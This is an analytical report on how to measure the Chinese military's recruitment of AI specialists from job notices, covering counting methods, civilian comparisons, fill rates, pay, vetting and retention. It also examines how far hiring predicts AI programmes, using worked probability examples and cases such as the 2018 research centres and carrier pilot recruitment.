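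Repeating the count exactly would be difficult. CSET's 2022 keyword list omits "unmanned", "speech recognition" and "feature extraction", which are in the 2023 list, yet the two reports have identical totals for both technical groups. The 2022 list is therefore probably incomplete. Neither list includes "large model" (大模型), the usual Chinese term for systems such as ChatGPT, so a new search with the old keywords would miss some of today's most obvious AI jobs.

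### A sounder way to count

A better count would start with the PLA's own position plans, where analysts can get them, and keep a copy of each original notice. Removing duplicates is difficult. AMPLYFI identified them by the part of the web address unique to each posting, so a job advertised again on a new page would probably have been counted twice. It also looked for duplicates only within each website, but this matters little because removing every posting from the three smaller boards would reduce the total by only about 5%. For PLA notices, comparing the employer, post title, duties and location would be safer. An analyst should mark a repeat in a later year instead of deleting it, since it could be an unfilled post or a new one.

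Vacancy counts should include the number of openings as well as the number of notices. CSET could not count openings because its dataset has no listed field for them. The two counts can differ greatly in PLA recruitment, where a single Audit Office brochure covers about 130 openings.

AI-labelled and AI-adjacent posts need separate totals. The share of AI posts in NUDT's latest officer plan ranges from 0% to 64% depending on the definition, and an average of the two figures would be meaningless. The 60th Research Institute's image-processing engineer would go in the AI-labelled total. Its aircraft designer would go in neither total unless the full posting listed relevant skills, even if the keyword search had flagged the post.

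Someone then has to read a random sample of the posts, including some that the keywords did not match. Suppose a plan has 10,000 technical posts and the keywords match 1,000 of them. The analyst reads 100 of the matches and finds that 70 involve AI, which suggests about 700 in total. She also reads 200 of the 9,000 unmatched posts and finds that four involve AI, or 2%, which suggests that the search missed another 180. Her estimate is

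(1,000 × 0.70) + (9,000 × 0.02) = 880.

The second part is much less certain than the first. Finding four posts in a sample of 200 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 5%, so the search could have missed fewer than 50 posts or as many as about 450. Reading more of the unmatched posts would narrow that range. Having a second reader classify the same sample independently would show how often the classification is in doubt.

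In a separate part of its study, on surveillance jobs, CSET did a similar check, reading 20 random postings for each keyword and dropping three keywords that produced irrelevant results. This is a sensible minimum, but a keyword with no errors in a sample of 20 could still return irrelevant postings up to about 14% of the time.

To measure change, an analyst needs to know what share of technical vacancies are for AI, over several years and for the same group of employers. The total number of AI vacancies can rise just because the PLA hired more people of every kind, or because more of its notices became available. A fixed list of keywords misses new terms, but an updated list may show growth when only the wording of the notices has changed. The easiest solution is to run both lists every year and publish both results.

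### The civilian baseline

A rising share of AI posts in the PLA could simply reflect a trend across the Chinese economy, so it needs a civilian comparison. China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026) reports that AI-related jobs made up 26.23% of "new economy" postings on the recruitment platform Maimai in January and February 2026, up from 2.29% a year earlier. The "new economy" means industries built on technologies such as the internet, cloud computing and AI.

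If AI-labelled posts had risen from 4% to 12% of the PLA's technical places over the same year, the PLA would have been changing more slowly than Chinese technology companies, because that is a threefold rise and the civilian share grew more than elevenfold. Without the civilian comparison, the rise would look like a dramatic change in military priorities.

Some of the civilian growth in AI postings probably comes from relabeling jobs. According to GMT8 Press' *Pulse* (2026), Maimai's total new-economy postings rose by 12.77% between early 2025 and early 2026. If the early 2025 total is set at 100, postings outside AI fell from about 98 to 83, a drop of 15%. Companies may have stopped hiring for some of those jobs or started calling them AI jobs.

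Another of Maimai's figures suggests relabelling. The share of new postings that explicitly required AI skills rose by about half, from 22.35% to 34.39%, while use of the AI-related label grew much faster. If both measures cover the same postings, nearly ten times as many jobs required AI skills in early 2025 as Maimai classed as AI-related, but only 1.3 times as many did a year later.

The reported size of the boom also varies by source and period. Maimai's AI postings rose about twelvefold in January and February, but 8.7-fold over January to April, according to GMT8 Press' *Maimai* (2026). Zhaopin, a rival platform, reported a 455% rise in the three weeks after the Spring Festival holiday, to about five and a half times the previous year's level. Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026) gives the same shares as China Daily, but both took them from Maimai, so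 Caixin's article does not independently confirm them.

Maimai's new-economy sector is a convenient baseline for the PLA but not a very good one. It includes many internet companies, which can change job titles quickly, while PLA employers mostly choose degree subjects from the state's list of disciplines, which is slow to add new terms. Civilian universities and state research institutes would be a closer match, as would the position table for China's national civil-service exam, which also lists accepted degrees. The analyst should apply the same keywords to PLA and civilian jobs and compare similar posts, such as research posts that require a doctorate.

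CSET's data provide part of such a comparison, since 6.1% of all technical postings had an AI keyword. But Peterson and colleagues do not say how many technical jobs the defence-affiliated employers advertised. If these employers advertised 400, their 81 AI postings would be 20% of the total, more than three times the general rate. If they advertised 2,000, the share would be 4%, and they would have been less interested in AI than average.

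## Are the advertised posts filled, and do the recruits stay?

The PLA does not fill every place it advertises. In 2018 it hired 5,700 people for 9,297 civilian places, a fill rate of about 61%. That figure is eight years old, comes from the first round under new rules, and combines engineers with nurses and accountants. Nobody seems to have published a newer figure, or one for AI posts. An outsider with a copy of the position plan could calculate one for the 2026 round, but it would take time.

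### Matching plans to hires

The lists of proposed recruits give each person's post and exam number, so an analyst can match recruits to the posts in the plan without keeping their names.

fill rate = (people listed − people who drop out) ÷ places advertised

Dropouts are easy to miss when counting recruits from the published lists. Under the announcement from the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department (中央军委政治工作部), an employer who loses a proposed recruit must choose a substitute and publish that name too. Suppose a plan has 50 AI-labelled places, the first lists name 32 people for them, and later lists add three substitutes. Counting every name gives 35 recruits, or 70% of places filled, but the substitutes replaced three of the original 32, so the correct count is still 32, or 64%.

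A missing list of proposed recruits would make filled posts look empty, so the analyst should call a post unfilled only when she has the lists for that employer. Counting every proposed recruit as a filled post would make the fill rate too high, because some will not get their degrees in time and others will leave during probation.

Employers may also withdraw places. Under the guide from 中央军委政治工作部, the PLA will usually cut or cancel arts and sport places that attract fewer than three applicants each. The guide has no such rule for engineers, but if the PLA quietly does the same for them, a cancelled engineering place would look like one it had failed to fill.

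Lists published earlier in the recruitment process help to show at which stage a search failed. The Political Work Department publishes the exam shortlists and the names of people approved for interview without an exam. If nobody is on the interview list for a doctoral post, the post probably attracted no eligible applicant. If three people are on the list and none was recruited, the employer rejected them, they failed a later check, or they went elsewhere.

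Applicant counts may offer a quicker way to check whether officer posts are filled. The 2023 table had a column for the number of people who had applied so far. One copy in circulation shows zero for every post, presumably because someone saved it just as registration opened. Copies saved daily would have shown which posts attracted no applicants.

Some posts can stay empty even when there are plenty of applicants overall, because each person can apply for only one. Suppose a post that needs an unusual doctorate attracts 1.5 eligible applicants on average, and that people choose independently. The chance that it gets none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. If half of the applicants fail a check or take another job, the average falls to 0.75 and the chance of an empty post rises to e^(−0.75), or 47%.

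### Posts that come back

A post that reappears the next year is possible evidence of a shortage, but an analyst first has to recognise it as a repeat. The post codes in the officer plan from 国防科技大学 contain the year, so they cannot be matched across years, and the analyst has to compare the posts themselves.

In 2023, NUDT's "College 1" advertised for a male lecturer with a physics doctorate to work on quantum information devices. The computer college's quantum post in the 2026–2027 plan could be the same job, still unfilled after three years, or a second job in a growing group. The two posts could also be unrelated, since "College 1" may not be the computer college.

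Even a certain match has at least three explanations, which the lists of recruits could partly separate.

| Explanation | Recruit listed after the first notice? | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recruit | No | Looser requirements or more disciplines the second time |
| Turnover | Yes | The first recruit has left |
| Growth | Yes | The first recruit is still there |

Dates can also help explain why a post is advertised again. Recruits from the 2026 round could not start before May 2026, so if a post reappeared in a batch before then, the new recruit cannot have quit. If a post reappears after about five years, it might only mean that a contract had ended. In 2022, for example, NUDT's College of Science offered civilians contracts that usually last five years, so anyone it hired that winter may finish in 2027 or 2028.

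The College of Science also left its notice open indefinitely, and 军事科学院系统工程研究院 calls its needs "long-term", so finding either notice twice is not evidence of re-advertising. The officer notice from 国防大学 is more promising because it was explicitly for a second batch in 2025. It accepted people who had graduated as early as December 2024, some of whom could presumably have applied to the first batch. Comparing the posts in the two batches would show whether the university was trying again to fill the same posts or recruiting for new ones.

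### Enough recruits, but not the best students

The most recent broad study of recruiting difficulty is *Filling the Ranks*, a report on the Chinese navy by Richter and Arostegui, published in May 2026 by the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College (China Maritime Report 53). It concludes that the navy generally gets the numbers it wants but struggles to attract students who do well in science and technology, because they can expect well-paid civilian jobs. Recruiting is hardest in the cities, where young people are used to more comfort and freedom than the navy offers.

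They also found that recruiting officials are overworked and that universities give military recruitment little effective help. These problems probably matter more for recruiting specialists than sailors. An overworked official can still fill a quota with willing school-leavers, but finding a doctoral student in computer vision and persuading her to apply takes time and, preferably, an introduction from a professor.

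Most navy recruits are conscripts, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI laboratories. A civilian researcher in Changsha does not spend months at sea, but the study's argument about competition from better-paid jobs applies most easily to the laboratories.

Mei and Blasko, writing with Roderick Lee in 2022, cite complaints in the PLA's own press that units could not use the recruits they got and did not get the ones they needed. Some college students left after their first term because they felt the PLA was wasting their skills. This happened even though recruiters had begun using social media and large datasets to look for particular skills, which the PLA calls "precision recruitment". The complaints were again mostly about conscripts, but a machine-learning graduate who ends up maintaining an office network would have the same grievance.

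Education levels have risen greatly, so these complaints are not evidence of a general lack of educated people. In 2003, only one of the 119 people in a direct intake by the Nanjing Military Region had a bachelor's degree. Every post in NUDT's latest officer plan requires a doctorate.

The PLA still has trouble attracting the strongest students. In the South China Morning Post's *Can China fix youth unemployment woes with military recruitment drive?*, Zhou, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, says that outstanding pupils in Beijing and Shanghai prefer universities such as Peking and Tsinghua to military academies. If so, the PLA loses some of its best potential AI officers at 18, long before they could apply for an advertised laboratory job.

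### What the PLA pays

The CMC Audit Office (中央军委审计署) gives unusually clear pay figures in its brochure for the 2026 recruitment round. They are also a useful guide to pay in other PLA civilian jobs, because the PLA has a single pay system for its civilians and auditors get only a few hundred yuan a month extra.

| Post | Date of notice | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| New civilian in Beijing, bachelor's degree | 2025 | About 11,000 yuan a month, take-home |
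| New civilian in Beijing, master's degree | 2025 | About 12,000 yuan a month, take-home |
| New civilian in Beijing, doctorate | 2025 | About 15,000 yuan a month, take-home |
| NUDT College of Science, civilian with a doctorate | 2022 | 180,000 yuan a year, plus research allowances |
| NUDT College of Science, full-time contract specialist | 2022 | Up to 1 million yuan a year before tax |
| NUDT aerospace college, scientist returning from abroad | 2024 | At least 600,000 yuan a year |

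The Beijing figures include housing subsidies and rise with the level of degree. The brochure doesn't distinguish by subject, so someone with a new doctorate in machine learning would start on roughly the same pay as someone with a new doctorate in accounting. That pay is good for an accountant, but whether it is good for a machine-learning specialist depends on what a technology company would pay.

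Those companies are recruiting heavily for AI-related jobs, which make up about 80% of the openings in Alibaba's recruitment of 2027 graduates and more than 90% in Baidu's, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026). The recruitment platform Zhaopin counted 2.24 vacancies for every AI engineer looking for work in the second quarter of 2026, or about 0.45 job-seekers per vacancy. The PLA's 2021 exam had about nine candidates per place. The years and methods differ, but the gap is about twentyfold, so strong competition for PLA jobs in general is weak evidence of competition for its AI jobs.

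An industry analyst told Global Times that companies were offering scarce AI specialists high salaries and shares, and that young researchers who solved important problems could rise faster than before. The article gives no typical salary, so we can't use it to measure how far PLA pay lags behind. The PLA's own offers are a rough guide to the pay needed to recruit such specialists. NUDT's aerospace college promised returning scientists more than three times the College of Science's basic civilian pay, with a settling-in grant of at least 600,000 yuan for those who took permanent civilian posts. The pay was higher partly because these recruits would become professors. Even so, the college would hardly offer so much if it could recruit them on the ordinary pay scale.

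NUDT can also hire people who keep their current jobs. The College of Science offered part-time contracts worth up to 80,000 yuan a month before tax, for at least two months' work a year. A senior AI scientist might accept one while keeping a university chair. This would help the laboratory but leave any full-time post unfilled.

### Vetting, consent and backing out

Another obstacle, besides money, is that the guide from 中央军委政治工作部 requires applicants who already have a job to get their employer's consent and bring a stamped letter to the interview. An engineer at Baidu would therefore have to tell the company, before the PLA had offered her a job, that she wanted to leave. New graduates don't have this problem, so the rule makes it harder to recruit people who have already built AI systems than to recruit beginners.

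Political vetting removes further candidates. The guide rules out people with recorded contact with certain foreign organisations, people who have spread politically objectionable statements, and people whose relatives or close contacts have criminal convictions for endangering national security. Studying abroad does not in itself disqualify candidates, even for officer posts. 国防大学, for example, was willing to consider new graduates of foreign universities in the QS world top 200. The PLA publishes no figures on how many AI researchers it rejects because of foreign contacts.

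A rejection at vetting matters most when there is only one place. Employers normally select 120% of the number they need before vetting, but for one place that is 1.2 people, and the rules do not specify how to round it. If nobody from this group is left, the employer can go back to other shortlisted candidates who scored at least 60 in the interview and passed the medical. There may be no such candidates for a specialist post in radar image recognition, although a popular office job will have several.

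The 2026 announcement also barred anyone who, in the previous three years, had given up a civilian post after appearing on a public list of proposed recruits. Withdrawals are presumably not very rare, since the PLA made a rule against them, but it is unknown how common they are or what share are in AI. The rule does little to deter people who could work at a company like Alibaba, because losing access to PLA civilian jobs for three years is a real penalty mainly for those who want a secure government post.

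### What the PLA can offer instead

Job security is probably the PLA's main attraction for civilian recruits. The Academy of Military Sciences' Systems Engineering Institute (军事科学院系统工程研究院) tells applicants that civilians hold formally established posts and have the rights of state employees, a status many Chinese families value. The contracts limit this security, but a five-year contract may still look secure to a programmer who has seen an internet company cut staff.

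The benefits are also substantial. Civilians get medical subsidies, paid leave and, in some cases, military housing at a controlled rent. Their children may be able to attend a military kindergarten. In Beijing they can also compete for permanent residence, which is limited by quota and favours highly qualified people. New officers at NUDT's College of Science were offered free medical care and either a flat or a rent allowance, on top of basic pay of 160,000 yuan a year after tax. Comparing salaries alone would therefore exaggerate the PLA's disadvantage, particularly for someone with a young family.

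A poor job market also helps the PLA recruit. Mei and Blasko report that urban youth unemployment had reached 19.3% by June 2022, and the education ministry had already asked the PLA to create openings for graduates. The PLA was also giving preference for civilian posts to college students who had served as conscripts, so conscripting more students could gradually enlarge the pool of technical applicants.

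But unemployment among graduates in general does not push AI specialists towards the PLA if companies are competing for them. In Chinese online job advertisements from early 2026, AI had reduced demand mainly for entry-level and mid-level work. A graduate with ordinary programming skills may therefore find the PLA more attractive than in the past, while one who can train large models finds it less attractive.

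### Do they stay?

The PLA publishes no retention rate for civilian engineers or directly selected officers. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a researcher's scientific papers still list a PLA laboratory as her affiliation, but a researcher who stops publishing may have moved to secret work rather than left.

The PLA has more control over how long technicians stay. Targeted-training NCOs commit to at least five years, and regulations issued in 2022 give the PLA more room to keep experienced NCOs beyond the normal limit for their rank. The regulations also separate technical NCOs from those in leadership posts. A drone technician can therefore have a career while staying in technical work, which removes one common reason for leaving.

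Civilian AI engineers are harder to retain. By the end of a five-year contract, an engineer has gained experience, and companies that would not have considered her before may now want to hire her. Whether she leaves will depend partly on the work the PLA gave her. Interesting data and a serious project could keep her despite modest pay, but the 2022 complaints about wasted skills suggest that dull work could push her to leave.

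On balance, the evidence suggests that the PLA finds it harder to recruit and keep AI specialists than most other staff. There are no fill or retention rates for AI posts to test this directly, so the case rests mainly on the civilian job market and the navy's trouble with strong science students. The case is strongest for experienced engineers and people with good AI doctorates, is weak for general programmers, and hardly applies to vocational technicians.

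However, the PLA can have difficulty attracting AI specialists without leaving many posts empty. NUDT's standing is high enough that it may well find 11 suitable people for its latest officer plan, even if most of the best candidates never consider applying. An employer can also fill a post by accepting a weaker candidate, which would be consistent with what Richter and Arostegui found in the navy. For posts with a written exam, the lowest successful scores in the published lists might reveal some of these cases, if the analyst compares only people who sat the same specialist paper.

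## Does hiring predict a military AI programme?

A recruitment notice is direct evidence only that an employer wants to hire someone. Before an AI vacancy can lead to an AI system in service, someone has to take the job and join a team that works on AI, the team has to get funding for a particular project, the project has to produce a prototype, and the PLA has to adopt it. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

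### From notice to system

Advertised posts often go unfilled, and the PLA filled only about 61% of its civilian places in 2018. Even a filled post may not lead to a new programme. NUDT's latest officer plan gives no college or unit more than two recruits, which is enough to strengthen an existing team but hardly enough to form a new one. A recruit with a machine-learning doctorate may also spend her first year teaching programming to cadets.

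A team also needs a funded project with a definite aim to count as a programme. Researchers can publish papers about drone swarms for years on general research money without the PLA having asked for a swarm. Even a project the PLA pays for may be only a cheap trial.

Hiring matters less for getting a prototype into service than for the earlier steps. Chinese defence experts cited in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* worry about securing networks, keeping communications working in an intense war, and developing trustworthy AI. Hiring more AI researchers would help with the last of these. But a unit may be unable to use even good software if jamming cuts its radio links.

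Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds 70% of the time once the previous one has succeeded. The chance of getting all the way from a notice to a system in service would be

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Each step is likely to succeed, but there is only a 17% chance that all five will.

A unit may also advertise for people to run a project, or even a working system, that it already has. The notice is then a result of the programme and gives little evidence of what the unit will do next. An analyst therefore has to decide whether she is using a notice to detect an existing programme or to forecast a new one.

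### Reasons to trust a notice, and other explanations

The best argument for trusting recruitment notices is that they commit the employer to filling a scarce authorised post and paying a salary for years. A unit that gives a post to a computer-vision specialist cannot give it to a doctor or an accountant. A false requirement would also attract the wrong applicants.

Purchasing documents are credible for a similar reason. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how openly the PLA described sensitive needs in space, cyber operations and psychological warfare. They think it was trying to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry, who can't bid unless they know what the PLA wants to buy.

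A genuine AI vacancy may have nothing to do with a new programme. The employer may be replacing someone who left, or turning a uniformed post into a civilian one. Both explanations count against growth, but not against the existence of a programme. If a unit immediately tries to replace an AI engineer who resigned, that is mild evidence that the work matters to it.

Teaching is another possible reason for a vacancy. Wang and colleagues report that the PLA announced the Information Support Force's new university, formerly NUDT's College of Information and Communication, in June 2025. It offers ten majors, including big data and "intelligent vision". The university has to employ people who can teach intelligent vision even if the force has no computer-vision project.

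Some posts are labelled AI only because the term is fashionable. If a post's title has changed since the last notice but the required disciplines and duties have not, the new title is weak evidence of an AI programme.

The PLA could post false notices to mislead foreign analysts, but this would be awkward because real people would apply, and the unit would have to turn them away or employ them. A unit could hide a project more easily by wording the notice vaguely or not posting one.

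A military can signal its plans much more easily through publicity than through hiring. In April 2026 the navy released a video in which a fictional 19-year-old called He Jian joins three officers whose names sound like those of China's three aircraft carriers. *China Teases New Aircraft Carrier in Video, Vows to Build Up Islands* (Woo and Chen, 2026) reported that viewers took his name as a hint that the next carrier would be nuclear-powered. The navy did not have to authorise a post for He Jian, so his "recruitment" is weaker evidence than a line in a position plan.

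### How much should one notice change an analyst's mind?

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any notices, an analyst believes that 200 of 1,000 PLA units, or 20%, have an AI programme. She expects 60% of the units with a programme to advertise an AI post this year. She also expects 30% of the units without one to do so, because they may need teachers or replacements.

She should then expect notices from 120 units with a programme and 240 without. A notice therefore raises the probability that a unit has a programme from 20% to 33% (120 of 360). Units with a programme are twice as likely to advertise, but units without one are four times as common, so they still post most of the notices.

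The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the programme exists than if it doesn't. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by a likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%.

Now suppose that 40% of the units with a programme publish a tender for AI software, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that, among units with a programme, those that advertise posts are no more likely than the rest to publish a tender, and that the same is true among units without a programme. Of the units that have already advertised a post, 48 with a programme and 24 without will also publish a tender. The probability that a unit has a programme therefore rises to 48 ÷ 72, or 67%, if it does both.

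A tender adds less to the evidence from a recruitment notice if both documents come from one budget decision. For example, a headquarters might give a unit money to modernise its computer office. The unit hires a programmer, buys some software and puts the word "intelligent" in both documents. An analyst who has seen the notice would not be very surprised by the tender, whether or not there is an AI programme.

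If 25% of the advertising units without a programme publish a tender, instead of 10%, 60 units without a programme will have published one, compared with the same 48 units with a programme. The probability that a unit with both an advertisement and a tender has a programme then rises only to 44%. If every unit that advertises a post also publishes a tender, the tender adds no information and the probability stays at 33%.

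The purpose of the shared budget also matters. If the headquarters was funding a named AI project, a mention of it in either document would be strong evidence, but a mention in the second would still add little to the first.

The same method applies when a unit posts no notice. In the example, 80 units with a programme and 560 without one do not advertise, so an analyst who finds no notice should lower her estimate from 20% to 12.5%. An AI-adjacent notice might hardly change the 20% estimate. If units with a programme were only 10% more likely than other units to post one, finding it would raise the estimate to about 22%.

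Nobody seems to have measured the real likelihood ratios. Doing so would require a list of units known to have AI programmes, a list of similar units known not to, and several years of notices from both. Wang and colleagues leave open the similar question of whether PLA research papers reliably give early warning of what the PLA will field.

How much a recruitment notice adds to the evidence for a claim depends on how likely the claim already was. The PLA as a whole certainly has AI projects, so one more vacancy adds almost nothing. Notices are more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a particular institute is working on sonar.

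### Checking against what the PLA tries to buy

CSET's study of PLA requests for AI systems, published in February 2026, is the best public cross-check on vacancies. Probasco and colleagues found more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, using the same method as CSET's study of contract awards. They then read a large subset by hand, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

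The requests are far more specific than most job notices. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Several were for software to recognise underwater targets from sonar data. Another was for a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten languages. A unit running that system might need linguists as well as programmers, and a search of vacancies for AI keywords would miss the notices for linguists.

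Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapons system. They conclude that many of the requests were probably trials, and that the PLA may have expected little of each one. They could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked or that the PLA adopted.

These deadlines make it harder to match purchases with vacancies. A civilian recruit from the open round takes at least six months to arrive, so a three-month trial could end before the unit finishes interviewing. A unit can therefore run several AI trials without advertising any AI posts. If it buys a trial system and a year later advertises for someone to maintain such systems, that sequence is better evidence of adoption than either document alone.

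Dividing the 2,857 contract awards that CSET found by the 9,000 requests from the same two years doesn't give the share of requests that led to a contract. The requests include statements of intent, procurement announcements, calls for quotations and open tenders, so one purchase may appear several times. The count of awards would also leave out contracts that the PLA requested in late 2024 but awarded after the data end.

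An award is still stronger evidence than a request, because it shows that the PLA chose a supplier. McFaul and colleagues found that 11 of the 15 organisations that won the most awards were state-owned companies or defence-affiliated research institutions.

The requests CSET studied are hard to classify, much as vacancies are. Some of the space requests were for an "algorithm", which could mean AI or ordinary orbital calculations, and CSET included them. Requests for network maintenance seldom named an AI technique, although most involved collecting and analysing a lot of data. If an analyst classifies job titles as broadly, both sources will exaggerate the amount of AI work, and agreement between them will be weaker evidence than it seems. Other researchers can't easily check the classification, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withheld references to them.

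### Checking against what the PLA writes

The RAND paper by Wang and colleagues offers a different check. Most of the research they found in 16 journals from January 2024 to July 2025 was about improving "kill chains", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

For two of the most ambitious uses, speeding up decisions in battle and getting several machines to work together, they found only conceptual discussion, with no concrete applications or published results. They did find reports from several regions that units were using AI to manage logistics information, and many articles about AI in education and simulated training.

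An AI vacancy in logistics may therefore be closer to a working system than a vacancy in swarm research. Secrecy could produce the same pattern, though, since the PLA has less reason to hide a warehouse system than a targeting system. The researchers may also have missed relevant work, because they sometimes had access only to abstracts and built up the review's list of journals as they went along.

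Wang and colleagues also looked at journal papers by staff of NUDT's College of Intelligence Science, which has no posts in the university's latest officer plan. Papers can reveal an established team that isn't hiring, but they are less useful for finding a new team, which may take a year or two to publish anything.

A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post found evidence from a slightly later stage than hiring. Two dozen tenders and patents showed the Chinese military trying to use AI to help drones recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. In one patent filing, Beihang University described using the DeepSeek language model to improve a drone swarm's decisions when it attacks small, slow, low-flying targets.

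A patent filing shows that someone has worked out a design, but not that anyone has built it. This fits fairly well with RAND's finding that by 2025 the PLA was paying for work on drone teams, but there was little public evidence that such teams were in service. "Unmanned intelligent" forces did appear in Beijing's military parade that September, but a parade can show only that the vehicles exist, not how much they can do without an operator.

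### The Information Support Force

The Information Support Force had at most 140 targeted-training places in AI and drones in 2025. Its AI purchases are harder to establish because CSET's study groups procurement requests by task rather than by buyer, and its data end eight months after the PLA created the force. An analyst can therefore compare the subjects of the recruitment and the procurement requests, but can't compare this force's hiring with its purchases.

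The subjects match reasonably well. Xi has described the force as a pillar of the PLA's network information system, and the PLA's requests included tools to detect intrusions, display network traffic and transfer data between aircraft and forces on the surface. But an organisation that runs networks would want data specialists and monitoring software even without an AI programme. In the terms of the worked example, the likelihood ratio is probably not much above one. The drone tenders that Reuters found don't strengthen the case, because they are evidence about the Chinese military in general rather than this force.

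The new university could also make the number of AI posts seem to rise at the force and fall at NUDT, when the same lecturers had only changed employer.

The evidence so far supports only the claim that the force is interested in AI and trains people in related subjects. A contract in its own name for a system its recruits could operate would support a stronger claim.

### The two research centres of 2018

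In early 2018 the PLA's National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology set up two research centres in Beijing, one for AI and one for unmanned systems. According to CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which draws on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, each centre had more than 100 research staff within about a year. SenseTime, then one of China's leading AI companies, had roughly 600 research staff.

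Sources disagree about where the institute and the AI centre belong in the PLA. CNAS puts the institute under NUDT, but Kania places the AI centre under the Academy of Military Sciences. An analyst who sorts vacancies by parent organisation could therefore attribute more than 200 researchers to the wrong one.

The centres grew faster than open recruitment would normally allow. The first civilian round under the PLA's new rules did not open until July 2018, and successful applicants would have taken months to arrive, so most of the staff probably came from other PLA institutes and universities. If so, anyone watching public vacancies would have had little warning of what CNAS considered one of the largest government AI research organisations in the world.

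The AI centre's staff did basic research on machine learning for robotics, swarm networking, wireless communications and cybersecurity. CNAS thought they probably also did classified work. The results of this research are much less clear, because no good public source seems to connect either centre with a particular system in service.

Six or seven years after the centres opened, RAND searched the literature and found only concepts for machines working together, the subject closest to the centres' research on swarms. The research may have been slow to produce results, or the results may be secret. The centres show that the PLA had assembled a substantial number of AI researchers by 2019, but not that the researchers' work reached an operational unit.

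### The navy's carrier pilots

Carrier aviation is a useful comparison because outsiders can see the ships. In *What China's carrier recruitment drive says about PLA Navy's long-term ambitions*, Dominguez (2026) described a change from a stopgap supply of pilots to a permanent one. The navy used to rely mainly on experienced pilots from operational squadrons, but it now recruits more school-leavers and university graduates and trains them for carriers from the start.

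Navy pilot recruitment is better evidence of a lasting need than most AI vacancies are. The China Maritime Studies Institute notes that the navy recruits pilots through a programme separate from general conscription. A pilot who trains for years to land on a ship is also harder to move to other work than a computing graduate.

China already had two aircraft carriers in service when the navy's recruitment reforms became apparent in 2022, and a third, the Fujian, was under construction. The reforms did not predict these ships, which were publicly known by then. They are better evidence of how the navy intends to operate carriers over the long term than of whether it will build them.

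Wider recruitment can also be a sign of difficulty. Parker and Naradichiantama report in the institute's analysis that the navy faces an ageing population and competition for pilots from civil aviation. It has responded by lowering entry requirements and training more women. A navy struggling to fill its existing places might take the same steps as one adding new places.

The Pentagon estimated that China would add six carriers by 2035, for a total of nine, but the article reports the forecast as nine more. Anyone who used the article's figure to judge whether the navy was recruiting enough pilots would assume a fleet of 12.

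Shipyard progress is a more direct check than pilot recruitment, which could not have produced an estimate of when the fourth carrier will enter service. CSIS's *A New Supercarrier Emerges* found that in October 2026 the ship was at about the same stage as the Fujian in May 2021. The Fujian entered service four and a half years later, in November 2025. At the same pace, the new ship would enter service in spring 2031, although CSIS warns that its different size and design could change the timetable.

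Even with ships and a training system in place, recruits take a long time to reach their posts. Xinhua's *China's first female shipborne aircraft pilots to join active service* (2026) reports that the women the navy recruited in 2023 were assigned to front-line units in November 2026. They already had degrees when they started. An AI laboratory can put a new researcher to work much sooner, but a force that has to train its own operators may face a similar delay.

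Headlines in this coverage can also mislead. *PLA Navy's first female shipborne pilots pass graduation assessment* (Liang, 2026) quotes an expert who explains that these women fly helicopters, but a reader who saw only the headline might assume they fly carrier fighters. The term "AI engineer" is at least as easy to misread.

### When hiring leads nowhere

It is hard to find a documented case in which the PLA hired AI specialists and nothing came of it, but that doesn't mean such cases are rare. The PLA has little reason to announce a failed project, and a laboratory that abandons one can move its staff to other work.

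Naval aviation is a partial parallel. The navy retrained a group of pilots as surface-warfare officers in a "Pilot-Captain Class" meant to produce carrier commanders. Parker and Naradichiantama traced nine graduates. Only one was reportedly considered for command of a carrier, and he never got it. The known carrier commanders came from the surface-warfare branch instead.

The training was useful, since graduates went on to command frigates, destroyers and groups of ships. But an analyst who forecast, when the class began, that its graduates would command China's carriers would have been wrong, even though the navy had selected and trained them with a clear purpose in mind.

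Indirect signs of a failed AI project might include team members starting to publish on other subjects, or the unit no longer advertising for their speciality. A second tender for the same kind of system is ambiguous, because the first trial could have failed or gone well enough for the unit to want a bigger version. Comparing the budgets and technical requirements of the two tenders might help to show which.

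### Choosing the right word

Saying that a PLA unit has an "AI programme" is a much stronger claim than saying that it is interested in AI. The following thresholds are a reasonable way to distinguish such claims.

| Word | Evidence that would justify it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | An AI-labelled post or a request for an AI system | A post open to computer scientists |
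| Capacity | A group of AI specialists known to be at work, for example from staff lists or a series of papers | A number of advertised places |
| Programme | A named organisation with a specific aim, staff and continuing funds, preferably confirmed by two sources that do not depend on the same budget decision | Several AI notices from one employer, or one small trial contract |
| Fielded system | Regular use by an operational unit, for example in repeated exercises | A prototype, a patent or an appearance in a parade |

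A single good notice is enough to show "interest". The 2018 centres meet the standard for "capacity", at least as of 2019, but any claim about the present would require checking that the teams still exist. Some of the logistics software in RAND's review may qualify as fielded, although the evidence comes largely from the PLA's own media, which has an incentive to report success.

A unit does not have to pass through these stages in order. One that buys its AI from a supplier may have a fielded system but very little capacity.
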